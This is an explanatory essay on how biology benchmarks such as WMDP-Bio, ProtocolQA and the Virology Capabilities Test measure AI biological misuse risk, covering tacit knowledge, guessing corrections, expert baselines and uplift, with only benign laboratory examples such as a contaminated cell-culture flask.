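# Biology knowledge tests, troubleshooting tasks and hands-on skill as measures of AI misuse risk

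## What laboratory work demands and what a written test can ask

Large language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, including scientific papers, and answer questions in ordinary language. People can use the same biological knowledge for medicine or to do harm, so developers and outside researchers give these models biology tests to judge how much they could help someone who wants to do harm. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran an early version of these checks before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Most of the tests are written, and the leading models now outscore human specialists on many of them.

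Many biologists find this less alarming than it sounds, because they think making an experiment work was always harder than knowing the answer. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera notes that protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) have been public for decades, but that having one is still far from being able to carry it out. Olvera says that even moving liquid with a pipette, in effect a very precise eye dropper, can take a student more than fifty attempts. A reader who had worked with DNA replied under the essay that this was a slight exaggeration, since basic hand-eye coordination and some knowledge of the instrument are enough for most solutions.

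AI models can score well on biology tests even if laboratory work remains difficult. Researchers disagree about what test scores imply about wet-lab work, in which people handle cells, liquids and biological samples rather than work on a computer. Some read high scores as a warning. Others think that what actually stops people is a lack of skill that written tests don't measure. A third view is that low scores are reassuring but high scores are largely inconclusive.

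### Tacit knowledge and its three kinds

Tacit knowledge is know-how that practitioners have but seldom or never write down. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain and who summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". His motives were partly political. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Polanyi feared governments that wanted to plan science. Polanyi reasoned that if the essential knowledge was too personal for a state to possess, the state should leave scientists alone.

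In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, and concluded that it was more like learning a language than gathering pieces of information. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he recalls that he had never heard of Polanyi until a referee told him he was writing about tacit knowledge.

Researchers then applied the idea of tacit knowledge to weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented. *Bioweapons proliferation* (2006) examined biological weapons and found existing accounts of tacit knowledge insufficient for assessing a threat. One problem is that the term covers several different things.

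The division now used in the debate about AI comes from Revill and Jefferson, who adapted Collins's scheme in a 2014 paper on the biological weapons regime. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) describe its three categories in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*.

Weak tacit knowledge is know-how that could be put into words but usually is not. Collins, who calls his version "relational", says this can happen because people keep secrets or don't realise what a newcomer needs to hear. For example, if everyone in a laboratory lets a certain bottle warm up before opening it, nobody thinks to put that in the protocol.

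Somatic tacit knowledge is skill of the hands and senses acquired through practice. The standard example is riding a bicycle. In the laboratory, it might be knowing how hard to press a pipette's plunger with the thumb, which Olvera compares to a guitarist's pressure on a string.

Communal tacit knowledge is know-how spread across a group whose members have different expertise. Jefferson and colleagues cite an ethnography of an undergraduate team in iGEM, an annual competition in which students engineer living cells. As time ran short, each student did the procedures they had already mastered rather than stop to teach someone else. One student who had hoped to combine computer modelling with laboratory work gave up the laboratory work after a few weeks. The team could run its project, but probably no single member could have run it alone.

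Collins stresses that the kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to the learner. Until somebody spells out the relational kind, people can get it only by spending time with those who have it, just as with a bodily skill. So a biologist who says "you can't learn this from a text" may be right about existing texts, but someone might still be able to write one that teaches it.

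### Which kinds a language model could supply

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, suggested that language models would affect the three kinds of tacit knowledge unequally. Weak tacit knowledge, such as undocumented tweaks to a protocol, can be put into words, so a model that gives tailored instructions might supply it. Models may also lower the communal barrier, because they draw on many disciplines and could stand in for some of the colleagues a lone worker lacks. Somatic knowledge, such as the muscle memory of using a pipette, "may remain largely untouched".

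Sandbrink did not test this conjecture with an experiment. He called the tacit knowledge barrier a crucial open question and described the risks in general as still largely speculative.

The part about weak tacit knowledge is the most secure, since it follows almost from the definition: whatever people can put into words, a language model can in principle learn and repeat. (Whether anyone has written it down where a model could learn it is a separate matter.)

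The communal part is shakier, partly because similar terms are used for different things. Collins's third kind of tacit knowledge, "collective" knowledge, belongs to a society and its standards, and he thinks nobody will be able to make it explicit in the foreseeable future. In his example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the baking but can't judge how much variation in a loaf is acceptable. Revill and Jefferson's communal knowledge is closer to the pooled expertise of several specialists, and a model that has learned the literature of several fields plausibly covers some of that.

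AI models can supply some communal knowledge, but perhaps not much. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that a team creates this knowledge by working together, that no single member fully possesses it, and that it tends to disappear when the team splits up. If so, the members' published papers won't contain it, and a model trained on those papers won't have learned it. Ouagrham-Gormley also objects to analysts who treat all tacit knowledge as a stock of verbal tips. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues instead that communal knowledge can in principle still be classed as weak or somatic tacit knowledge. On that view, models should be able to supply the weak part. Whether models lower the communal barrier therefore depends a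 good deal on how communal knowledge is defined.

Collins holds that people can in principle explain somatic tacit knowledge, which is consistent with Sandbrink's view. A complete account of how a cyclist balances would let an engineer build a machine that rides a bicycle, but it would not let a reader ride one. For the same reason, Sandbrink expected that if the somatic barrier fell, it would be through laboratory robots that reduce manual work.

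Dennis describes the early years of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, when each laboratory depended on the one technician with "golden hands" who could get the reaction to work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, and a laboratory today needs only someone who knows how to operate it. The somatic barrier therefore depends on the equipment available, and it can shrink without anyone becoming more skilled.

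### One contaminated flask, four ways

Students practice cell culture by growing ordinary cells in a flask of nutrient liquid, called the medium, inside a warm incubator. Bacteria and fungi also grow well in these conditions, and Olvera notes that a single stray bacterium can overwhelm a culture within hours. A tester could base at least four different tests on this common problem of contamination.

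The simplest question tests recall. It asks which change in the medium commonly points to bacterial contamination, and one of the four options is that the liquid turns cloudy. A recall test is a written test, usually multiple choice, whose answers can be found in textbooks or papers. To answer this question correctly, a person needs to know the fact, which someone who has never seen a flask could learn from an evening's reading.

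A troubleshooting question describes an experiment that went wrong, and the test-taker must identify the cause or the remedy. For example, a student's flasks turn cloudy two days after every change of medium. A colleague who keeps flasks in the same incubator and feeds them from the same bottle has no trouble. What is the most likely cause, and what should the student check first?

The fact from the recall question helps little here, because the cloudiness is already in the question. The test-taker has to reason from the pattern, which makes the incubator and the bottle unlikely causes and leaves the student's handling or some item that only the student uses. To choose between those and pick an easy first check, an experienced person would draw on weak tacit knowledge about which lapses are common.

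But the question's writer has already noticed the cloudiness and the colleague's healthy flasks, decided that the shared bottle was worth mentioning, and left out many other facts about the laboratory that week. A novice (a person with little or no laboratory experience) with a spoiled flask has to do this sorting alone. If the novice asks a model for help and doesn't mention the colleague's healthy flasks, the model has to solve a harder problem than the one on the test.

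A photograph removes part of that assistance. Suppose the tester shows a microscope image with small dark specks between the cells and asks whether they are contamination or debris from dead cells. This is an image-based task, a question that nobody can answer without reading a figure, photograph, micrograph or gel (an image in which DNA fragments or proteins show up as bands). The test-taker must pick out the specks and interpret them without a written description, which takes a little of the trained eye that counts as somatic knowledge.

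A still image brings a written test only a little closer to laboratory work, because someone else decided that the flask was worth examining, focused the microscope and chose which part of the flask to show. The image also leaves out evidence that a person at the bench would gather, such as whether the specks move or whether there are more of them an hour later. Olvera mentions that experienced workers can notice the faint smell of a contaminated culture before anything looks wrong under the microscope.

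Keeping the flask clean for a month also takes physical skill. Every few days, the person has to open it, feed the cells and close it again without letting anything in. No question prompts them to look for a problem, and nobody tells them when something has gone wrong. One careless movement can ruin weeks of work, and the contamination shows up only later, when it is hard to tell which movement caused it. A student might earn full marks on the troubleshooting question by answering "poor sterile technique", but giving that answer does not improve the student's own technique.

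Jia and colleagues also separate these abilities. They class sterile work as a manual technique, spotting contamination as part of recognizing common failures, and diagnosing failures that no documentation covers as a much more advanced skill. They think people learn the manual techniques fairly quickly with practice, but critics dispute this.

Each of the four versions of the flask task adds a demand, but passing a later one doesn't guarantee passing an earlier one. A careful technician might keep cultures clean for years and still do badly on the written diagnosis. A language model can do well on the diagnosis but can't attempt the last task because it has no hands, so only a person can take that test, with or without a model's help.

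Written tests can also only cover knowledge that someone can put into words. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia author on a paper from the research organisation RAND, observes that tacit knowledge is no longer tacit once someone can do this. A troubleshooting question with an answer key is therefore a piece of weak tacit knowledge that a specialist has made explicit. A high score on many such questions is decent evidence that a model has a lot of weak tacit knowledge, but it is no direct evidence either way about somatic skill. How much that matters depends on which kind of knowledge people were lacking.

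### When a score bears on misuse

The advice about the flask is as useful to a hospital technician as to anyone else, so a correct answer is not worrying in itself. A test result is relevant to misuse when it helps show whether the model increases what a person with harmful intent could do. A correct answer may not show this because, for example, the person might have found it with a search engine or might be unable to carry it out. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that people without a grounding in the field cannot tell good guidance from bad, so a model's occasional errors set them back more than they would an expert.

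A test may also measure the wrong skill. Jia and colleagues point out that some expert judgement is hard to acquire but unnecessary for a dangerous outcome, while some physical skills are necessary but quick to learn. A model could get much better at that kind of judgement without changing anyone's ability to cause harm.

The same model, with the same test score, can help a trained biologist and a novice by very different amounts. The biologist already has the hands-on skill and may lack one piece of advice, whereas the novice lacks nearly everything. Sandbrink also raises an effect that no test score would measure. If an assistant makes laboratory work look more achievable, more people may try it, which raises the chance that one of them succeeds.

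The direct way to measure the link is to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources such as the internet alone. Suppose 30 of 100 novices keep a flask clean for a month using the internet, and 45 of another 100 do so using the internet and a model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. Without the first group, there would be no way to tell how much the model helped. In an early classroom exercise, students without scientific training gathered sensitive information from chatbots in an hour. Sandbrink criticized the exercise because no comparison group had looked for the same information on the internet.

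An expert baseline is the score that human specialists reach on the same test as the model under stated conditions. A cell biologist with ten minutes and no search engine would score lower than the same biologist with an afternoon and a library, so a claim that a model beats experts applies only to the conditions under which the experts were tested.

A test is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. A saturated test can still show that a new model knows the material, but not whether it knows more than the previous one, because the previous model's score was already close to the maximum.

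## How the recall, protocol and troubleshooting tests are built and scored

Companies that check their models for biological misuse risk mostly rely on the same few written tests. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight AI companies' evaluations in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. The public tests that came up most often were parts of WMDP, parts of LAB-Bench, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). OpenAI also has a private test developed with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents.

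WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, is the furthest from practical lab work, and VCT is the closest. The tests also differ in how many points a test-taker can score without knowing any biology, which affects the results more than one might expect.

### WMDP-Bio

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test that a consortium of academics and technical consultants wrote as a public stand-in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost at more than $200,000. The first version of the paper reported 1,520 biology questions, but the set researchers now use has 1,273. Each question has four options, one of them correct, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

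To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the writers asked about knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material or is closely related to it. Other specialists then looked for questions that were still too sensitive, and the team removed 122 biology questions and kept them private as a check. Two open models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the team tried to remove the tested knowledge from the models. This is some evidence, though from only two models, that the public questions can serve as a proxy for the more sensitive ones.

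One of the test's main purposes was to support unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses a chosen body of knowledge and keeps the rest. Li and colleagues' method cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to what guessing would give. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by only 1.5 points. A test used for unlearning has to cover many separate facts that researchers might need to remove, but it doesn't have to resemble laboratory work.

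A correct answer on WMDP-Bio therefore shows at most that the model has one relevant fact. Li and colleagues say that some questions touch on tacit knowledge, including the kind people use in troubleshooting. But Ho and Berg thought the questions often read like a science quiz, possibly because Li and colleagues had unlearning in mind.

WMDP-Bio is also less closely connected to its expert baseline than the other tests are to theirs. Li and colleagues compared their models with random guessing and GPT-4, which got 81.6% of the biology questions right. The human baseline that Ho and Berg plot comes from later work by other researchers.

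### Correcting for guesses, and guesses that aren't blind

With four options, a model that knows nothing scores 25% on average. Suppose that a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, with a chance *g* of being right each time. Its score *p* is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*. Solving for *k* gives the corrected score:

*k* = (*p* − *g*)/(1 − *g*)

For a score of 87%, this is 0.62 divided by 0.75, or about 83%. Counting the mistakes gives the same result. In 100 questions, the model gave 13 wrong answers. Blind guesses are wrong three times in four, so it must have guessed about 17 times and been right about four times.

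The correction is much larger for low scores than for high ones. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) report that Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, answered 560 of the 1,273 questions correctly. The correction lowers its score from 44% to 25%.

But the formula holds only if guesses are random, and guessers on WMDP-Bio can beat chance without knowing any biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, which the formula would convert to 28% "knowledge".

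O'Brien and colleagues then gave three models the four options without the question. Random guessing would have scored about 25%, but the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three picked the right answer on 405 questions, almost a third of the test. If their correct answers had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 180 questions, so the models were probably responding to the same cues in the options.

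*BenchMarker* (2026), a paper on flaws in multiple-choice tests, distinguishes two ways a model can answer from the options alone. It can pick the option that looks unlike the other three, which takes no knowledge of the subject. Or it can infer the question from the options and then answer it, which is much closer to taking the test as intended. WMDP-Bio's options are often long and specific enough for a model to infer the question, so the models probably used real biology to answer some of the 405 questions.

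Other evidence suggests that models still rely heavily on cues. O'Brien and colleagues trained a set of small models from scratch to test whether leaving out text on hazardous topics keeps a model ignorant of them. An ordinary model from this set scored 53% on the full test, with 73% on the 405 guessable questions and 43% on the remaining 868. After correction for guessing, it scored 37% on the full test and 24% without the guessable questions, so removing those questions reduces its apparent knowledge by about a third.

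Results from the models trained without the relevant text are more informative. The most strictly filtered one still scored 40% on the full test, where chance is 25%. O'Brien and colleagues also built a version that hides the options. They dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the options and kept 1,076. For each question, they measured the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers when given that answer alone, adjusted for length. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. Cues in the options probably explain a good part of the gap between 40% and 25%, but they may not explain all of it, because hiding the options also makes the test harder for a model that knows a little.

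Farrell and colleagues gave Gemma-2b-it each question with its four options in all 24 possible orders. The model got 560 questions right in the usual order, but only 172 right in all 24.

The problem also occurs in larger models and on other tests. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) studied models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, and found that one of them, Qwen3 32B, scored 13 points above chance when given only the answer options.

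Contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data, is a separate worry. It could easily happen with WMDP, which has been public since March 2024. O'Brien and colleagues guarded against this by including Llama 3.3, whose training data reportedly stops in December 2023. Llama 3.3 did best of the three models on the options-only test, at almost 55%, so memorised questions can't be the main reason models can so often answer from the options alone. The experiment doesn't show how much later models gain from having the test in their training data.

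Even with these cues, a very high score means that a model either knows a lot of biology or has memorised the test. If a model with 87% got all 405 guessable questions right, it would still have needed to answer about 81% of the other 868 correctly, or 75% after the correction. The cues matter more for middling scores, since a model at 45% might know a fair amount or might just pick long answers.

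### ProtocolQA and FigQA

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, released LAB-Bench in 2024 to test whether a model could be a useful biology research assistant. It was not designed to study misuse. It covers papers, databases, DNA sequences, figures and protocols. The original questions were multiple choice, which *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes as a concession that made grading easier.

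ProtocolQA tests troubleshooting. The question-writers planted an error in a laboratory protocol and described the disappointing result. The test-taker has to say what would fix the problem. In an invented example, the altered protocol calls for growing baker's yeast overnight in a refrigerator, and the flask is still clear in the morning. The right answer is to move the flask somewhere warm.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the safety document for two models that anyone can download, describes a harder version of the test. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the multiple-choice questions as short-answer questions and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of wet-lab experience. The median scientist scored 42%. The "consensus" score, presumably for their pooled answers, was 54%.

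These scores are low for errors that OpenAI calls egregious. Some of the scientists must have been working outside their field. Some sensible answers may also have failed to match the answer key, because a failed experiment often has more than one plausible cause.

Laurent and colleagues addressed this second problem in the 125 new protocol questions they wrote for LABBench2. The planted error had to cause an unambiguous failure, and the instructions tell the model to name a single important error because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes. This makes a correct answer more useful, because a novice given a list of six possible causes would have to try all six, even though the list may well contain the right one.

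The new protocols are also longer, and some come from experts' unpublished work. Across the whole suite, models scored 26 to 46 points lower on LABBench2 than on the original. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to open answers and more realistic settings. Because the questions changed too, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from removing the answer options.

Ho and Berg have a more basic objection to planted errors. They argue that a person who wanted to misuse biology could open the correct public protocol, so it is unclear what a model's ability to repair a doctored copy means.

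They are clearly right about the yeast example, because anyone with the published version could compare the two texts and find the wrong temperature without knowing anything about yeast. But if the protocol is correct and the incubator breaks down overnight, the flask looks the same in the morning and the person needs the same diagnosis, which the published protocol can't provide. A model that can infer from a clear flask that the culture was too cold could provide it. The correct protocol may also leave things out, since Laurent and colleagues remark that the main text of most papers describes the study incompletely.

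ProtocolQA measures some ability to diagnose a failure, but its question-writers can only introduce errors by changing what a protocol states. Someone who read the original protocol carefully would avoid those errors, but could still botch a transfer or mix a tube badly. A high score on ProtocolQA is therefore fairly good evidence that a model understands why the steps of a protocol are there, but rather weak evidence that it would help someone whose experiment failed even though they had the right instructions.

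OpenAI has since made a test, TroubleshootingBench, that avoids much of this. Scientists wrote down protocols they had used themselves and had to substantially change several steps of any that came from a publication, so no correct version is online. They then wrote three questions about each of 52 protocols, with realistic errors such as poor technique at one step. Twelve other PhD scientists took the test, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. The errors are still invented, but *K-Bench* (2026) describes a test from the company Benchling that uses real edits scientists made to published protocols.

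FigQA is the image-based part of LAB-Bench. The test-taker sees a figure from a scientific paper and answers a multiple-choice question that takes some interpretation. The original study included a human baseline. For the new version, contractors who had a biology-related PhD or were working towards one wrote open-ended questions about 101 figures. They were told to write questions that could not be answered from the rest of the paper.

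Laurent and colleagues ran these questions in three ways, giving the model the figure, the whole paper, or neither, in which case it had to find the paper first. Scores dropped at each step. The models were impressive at reading a figure they were given, but much less reliable at finding the right one.

A correct FigQA answer shows that a model can read a finished figure, already selected, tidied and labelled for publication. The microscope image of specks between cells in the flask example would be harder to interpret. Tests that use raw laboratory records are closer to that task.

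### OpenAI's test with Gryphon Scientific

The set that OpenAI made with Gryphon Scientific is multiple choice, like WMDP-Bio, but is meant to test knowledge that is hard to find. The tacit knowledge questions are meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field, so that a person would have to track down a paper's authors or know the right people to answer them. The troubleshooting questions are meant to have answers known only to people who have tried the procedure themselves. Together, the two kinds of question cover every stage of making a biological threat.

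The expert baselines are much higher than ProtocolQA's. The experts' consensus score was 80%, and an individual PhD at the 80th percentile scored 63%. If each question has four options, correcting for guessing lowers these scores to 73% and 51%. OpenAI doesn't say how many questions there are, how many options each has, how many experts took the test, or whether they could look things up.

If the questions work as OpenAI says, a correct answer shows that a model has picked up a piece of weak tacit knowledge that few people have written down, which is more relevant to misuse than a textbook fact. But a detail that only one research group knows might save a month of work or make no difference, and an outsider can't tell which kind of detail makes up most of the test.

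OpenAI has never published the Gryphon questions, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training, but outsiders can't check them for flaws either. Researchers discovered the problem with WMDP-Bio's long answers because they could download the test. The Gryphon questions may have no such giveaways, but readers have to trust OpenAI on that. Ho and Berg make the same complaint about most of the private biology evaluations that companies report. They accept that some of the secrecy keeps dangerous details from spreading, but they doubt that this explains all of it.

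### The Virology Capabilities Test

VCT comes from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the team recruited virologists by email and at a scientific conference. Recruits needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience and had almost six on average. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experimental situation, often with an image, and the test-taker must say what went wrong or what to do next.

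Other experts then reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. Non-experts tried to answer the questions with a web search, and the team removed any that the non-experts could solve. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The team excluded a small amount of material it judged too hazardous, along with general laboratory methods that aren't specific to virology.

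The web search step makes VCT more useful for judging misuse than the other tests. The most obvious reason a model's correct answer might not matter is that anybody could have looked it up. That may be true of answers on WMDP-Bio, but VCT rules it out because at least one person without the expertise has searched for each answer and failed to find it. This still doesn't measure uplift, since nobody used the answers to do anything.

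SecureBio measured the expert baseline by giving virologists questions chosen to match the specialities they had named. Even with internet access, they averaged only 22.1%.

Specialists do badly on VCT questions that other specialists wrote. SecureBio's explanation is that each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual experts were worse than expected at identifying this consensus. Leading models were surprisingly good at it, perhaps because they have learned from the writings of the whole field. A correct answer therefore shows that a model gives the advice a small group of experienced virologists would agree on, which will usually be good. But SecureBio also found a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the key, and it now wonders how to measure progress once expert opinion is no longer a reliable standard.

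The format is the other reason for the low scores.

### Why 22% on one test can beat 46% on another

SecureBio can run VCT with single-choice or open-ended questions, but the virologists took it in a multiple-response format. Test-takers see a list of statements and get credit only if they select every correct one and no incorrect ones.

Suppose a question has five statements, each of which can be true or false. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible answers, and only one earns the point. Someone guessing at random would be right about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on a four-option question.

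Partial knowledge also counts for less when a question requires the test-taker to judge every statement correctly. Someone who can rule out two of four options on a single-choice question, and guesses between the other two, scores 50% on average. Someone who is sure about three of five statements, and guesses the other two, averages only 25%, despite being about equally well informed. Correcting for blind guessing lowers these scores to 33% and 23%, so a gap remains.

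If every VCT question had five statements and mistakes fell independently, the virologists' score of 22.1% would mean that they judged about 74% of the statements correctly, which seems more plausible for specialists. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% in 2025, or about 85% of statements on the same assumptions. Its score is about twice the virologists', but the difference in how often they judged individual statements correctly may be smaller.

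Raw percentages on WMDP-Bio and VCT can't be compared because the tests use different formats. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, more than twice what specialist virologists score on VCT, and it would still score higher after correcting both results for guessing. A model that scores 87% on WMDP-Bio and 44% on VCT hasn't necessarily mastered recall and half-mastered troubleshooting, because some of the difference comes from how the tests are scored.

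The same questions can give different scores in different formats. Ho and Berg point out that models did better on VCT when they had to choose one option or write a free answer than in the multiple-response format. This is a little surprising, because the written version of ProtocolQA was the harder one. The difficulty of an open question seems to depend on which format it replaces and how generously the grader marks.

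It is safer to compare a model with experts who took the same questions in the same format, but those baselines need careful interpretation too. OpenAI also uses 350 unpublished virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, which it lists as multiple choice, and reports a human average of 40%, nearly double the 22.1% for VCT. The questions, the format and the choice of experts could each explain some of the difference, but OpenAI doesn't say which do.

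Even the best-known comparison on VCT, in which o3 scored 43.8% and the virologists 22.1%, is not quite like for like, because o3 answered the whole test while each virologist answered only questions in their own speciality. SecureBio therefore also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that virologist had answered, and o3 outscored 94% of them.

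## The case that troubleshooting scores are a warning

SecureBio thinks o3's lead over the virologists should worry people, and its reasoning is roughly as follows. Basic laboratory skills are common, and people who lack them can learn them fairly quickly. Novices mainly lack an expert's judgement, especially when an experiment fails. Troubleshooting tests sample that judgement, and models now match or beat specialists on them, so a model can supply expert judgement that used to be scarce.

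AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary published the same week as VCT, makes this case with more alarm. Two RAND researchers, Brent and McKelvey (2025), partly agree. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they argue that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than many safety assessments assume. But they also call the existing tests inadequate and worry that the tests make models look safer than they are, so they support the conclusion more than the use of test scores to reach it.

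### How long bench skills take to learn

In October 2026, Jia and colleagues ranked laboratory skills by how long people need to learn them.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting and sterile work | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures, such as contamination | Weeks to months |
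| Adapting a protocol to local equipment and conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no documentation covers | Years |

They object to calling all of this "tacit knowledge" because the term makes pipetting sound as hard to learn as a senior scientist's judgement.

Jia and colleagues argue that the easier skills are within reach, citing how many people have them. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students compete in iGEM each year. Amateurs work in community laboratories, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Jia and colleagues add that training material is easy to find and that many protocols work even with a fair amount of error.

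These numbers show that the skills are common, but they are much weaker evidence that someone can learn the skills alone, because nearly all of those students had teachers. A biology student uses equipment that somebody else maintains, follows a protocol that worked last year, and has an instructor close enough to notice a badly held pipette. Olvera thinks laboratory skill comes from this kind of mentorship. The iGEM team that Jefferson and colleagues described finished its project partly because each student stuck to procedures they had already mastered.

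The ranking partly accounts for this by listing a longer time for manual techniques without supervision. But only the first row separates supervised from unsupervised learning, and the estimates seem to be based on the experience of SecureBio's scientists (about 60 years combined) rather than on timing learners. Supervision probably matters more further down the table. In the flask example, a teacher would see a sleeve pass over the open flask and point it out long before the liquid turned cloudy.

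There is a little evidence about people working without a teacher. The teenagers are the closest example, though bacteria are far easier to grow than most animal cells. Brent and McKelvey cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses. The case shows that determined people can manage difficult technical work, but it is a single case, from chemistry.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a small laboratory pilot in 2024. Eight people tried basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that everybody did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many have suggested.

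The pilot supports the first step of SecureBio's argument but not the last, because Claude made no visible difference. With eight people and easy tasks, the pilot could have missed quite a large effect, and there was little room for improvement if everyone was already succeeding. The pilot makes it plausible that novices can learn simple techniques alone, but the claim that they could learn to keep cell cultures clean for a month is still mostly a guess.

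### Whether judgement is what novices lack

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier. Acquiring it often takes years of practice and mentors whom most people can't easily find. If a model has this judgement and provides it to anyone who asks, it removes the part of the barrier that takes longest to overcome through practice alone.

But Jia and colleagues also say that foundational skills are enough for the simplest route to misuse, and this claim and the warning about test scores can't both be fully true. If foundational skills are enough, a model that troubleshoots like a virologist adds little to a danger that already existed. The scores matter a great deal if expert judgement is necessary, but then inexperience was a better protection than they suggest.

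A more moderate version of the argument avoids the problem. Beginners fail at basic protocols all the time, often for reasons that any experienced colleague would recognise. They need someone who can tell them that day that, for example, their cells died because the medium was too old, which doesn't take a great scientist's judgement. That kind of help belongs in the middle of the ranking and is where a model's ability is least in doubt. This version doesn't depend on models replacing experts, and it seems the hardest to dismiss.

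### A written case and a real failure

The argument also depends on troubleshooting tests measuring the judgement that people use at the bench. AI Frontiers calls VCT a "reasonable proxy" for useful ability, because specialists drew many of the questions from niche problems in their own experiments. The web search check also supports this, because common failures have documented fixes, many of which a non-expert could find with a search engine. Questions that remain after that check should be nearer the bottom of the ranking, where learning takes years.

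As the flask example showed, a written case does part of the troubleshooting for the reader. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's tests, Cai (2025) explains that the team gives models the necessary information and then asks which factors are relevant and which to change. VCT therefore tests whether a model can tell relevant factors from irrelevant ones, but only among the factors that someone who knew the answer chose to include.

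A novice who asks a model for help may leave out the detail that matters, but the model can ask follow-up questions, as a good colleague would. Cai says VCT measures only single-turn exchanges, in which the model answers once. The test therefore leaves out both the novice's poor description, which makes real troubleshooting harder, and the follow-up questions, which make it easier.

It's hard to know which omission matters more, but for the models available in 2025 it was probably the poor descriptions. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of a large laboratory trial with novices, found that those models often gave wrong advice and coped much worse with low-quality prompts than 2026 models do. Some of them came from the same generation that was beating virologists on well-written questions. The gap in performance between well-written and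 poorly written questions was therefore real, and it seems to be narrowing.

### How far ahead of specialists the models are

Strong evidence supports the claim that models match specialists on VCT itself. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, outscored 53% of the virologists on questions in their own fields. Gemini 1.5 Pro outscored 67% of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75% and o1 89%. Anthropic says Claude went from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year.

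On other troubleshooting tests in 2025, AI models scored closer to human experts. According to AI Frontiers, o3 scored 78% on ProtocolQA, against 79% for human experts. On BioLP-bench, which covers common laboratory protocols, o4-mini scored 34% and experts averaged 38%.

OpenAI removed the answer options from ProtocolQA, and in July 2025 all the models it tested on this version scored below the median scientist's 42%. The company had earlier reported 43% for o3, but that score dropped after it did more to remove contamination. A model that can pick the right remedy from four options can't always name it without them, and a novice with a failed experiment has no list of remedies to show the model.

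In 2025, the models had passed specialists on VCT, which had the hardest questions and the most demanding scoring, but not on open-ended ProtocolQA, a simpler test where they had to write the answer. This pattern would be odd if both tests measured a single troubleshooting skill. It makes more sense if VCT rewards broad knowledge of virology, which models have in abundance, and open-ended ProtocolQA rewards committing to one diagnosis.

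### Who would gain from the advice

An article in AI Frontiers links troubleshooting scores to risk through the number of people who have the relevant skills. It says that a few hundred virologists from top programmes have had these skills, and that few if any of them have wanted to cause harm. It argues that if a chatbot gives the same skills to hundreds of millions of users, the chance that someone with bad intentions has them rises by orders of magnitude.

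This estimate treats a person who can ask a virologist's questions as equal to a virologist. A virologist also has hands-on training and a working laboratory, and most chatbot users have neither. AI Frontiers concedes that no freely available model could do everything for a user with no expertise, but it does not adjust its estimate of the increase to account for this.

A better count includes only people who have some bench training but lack specialist advice. American universities alone award 131,500 biology degrees a year, or more than a million in a decade. Many of these graduates would be out of practice in a laboratory by now, and hardly any would want to hurt anyone, but the group is still thousands of times larger than a few hundred.

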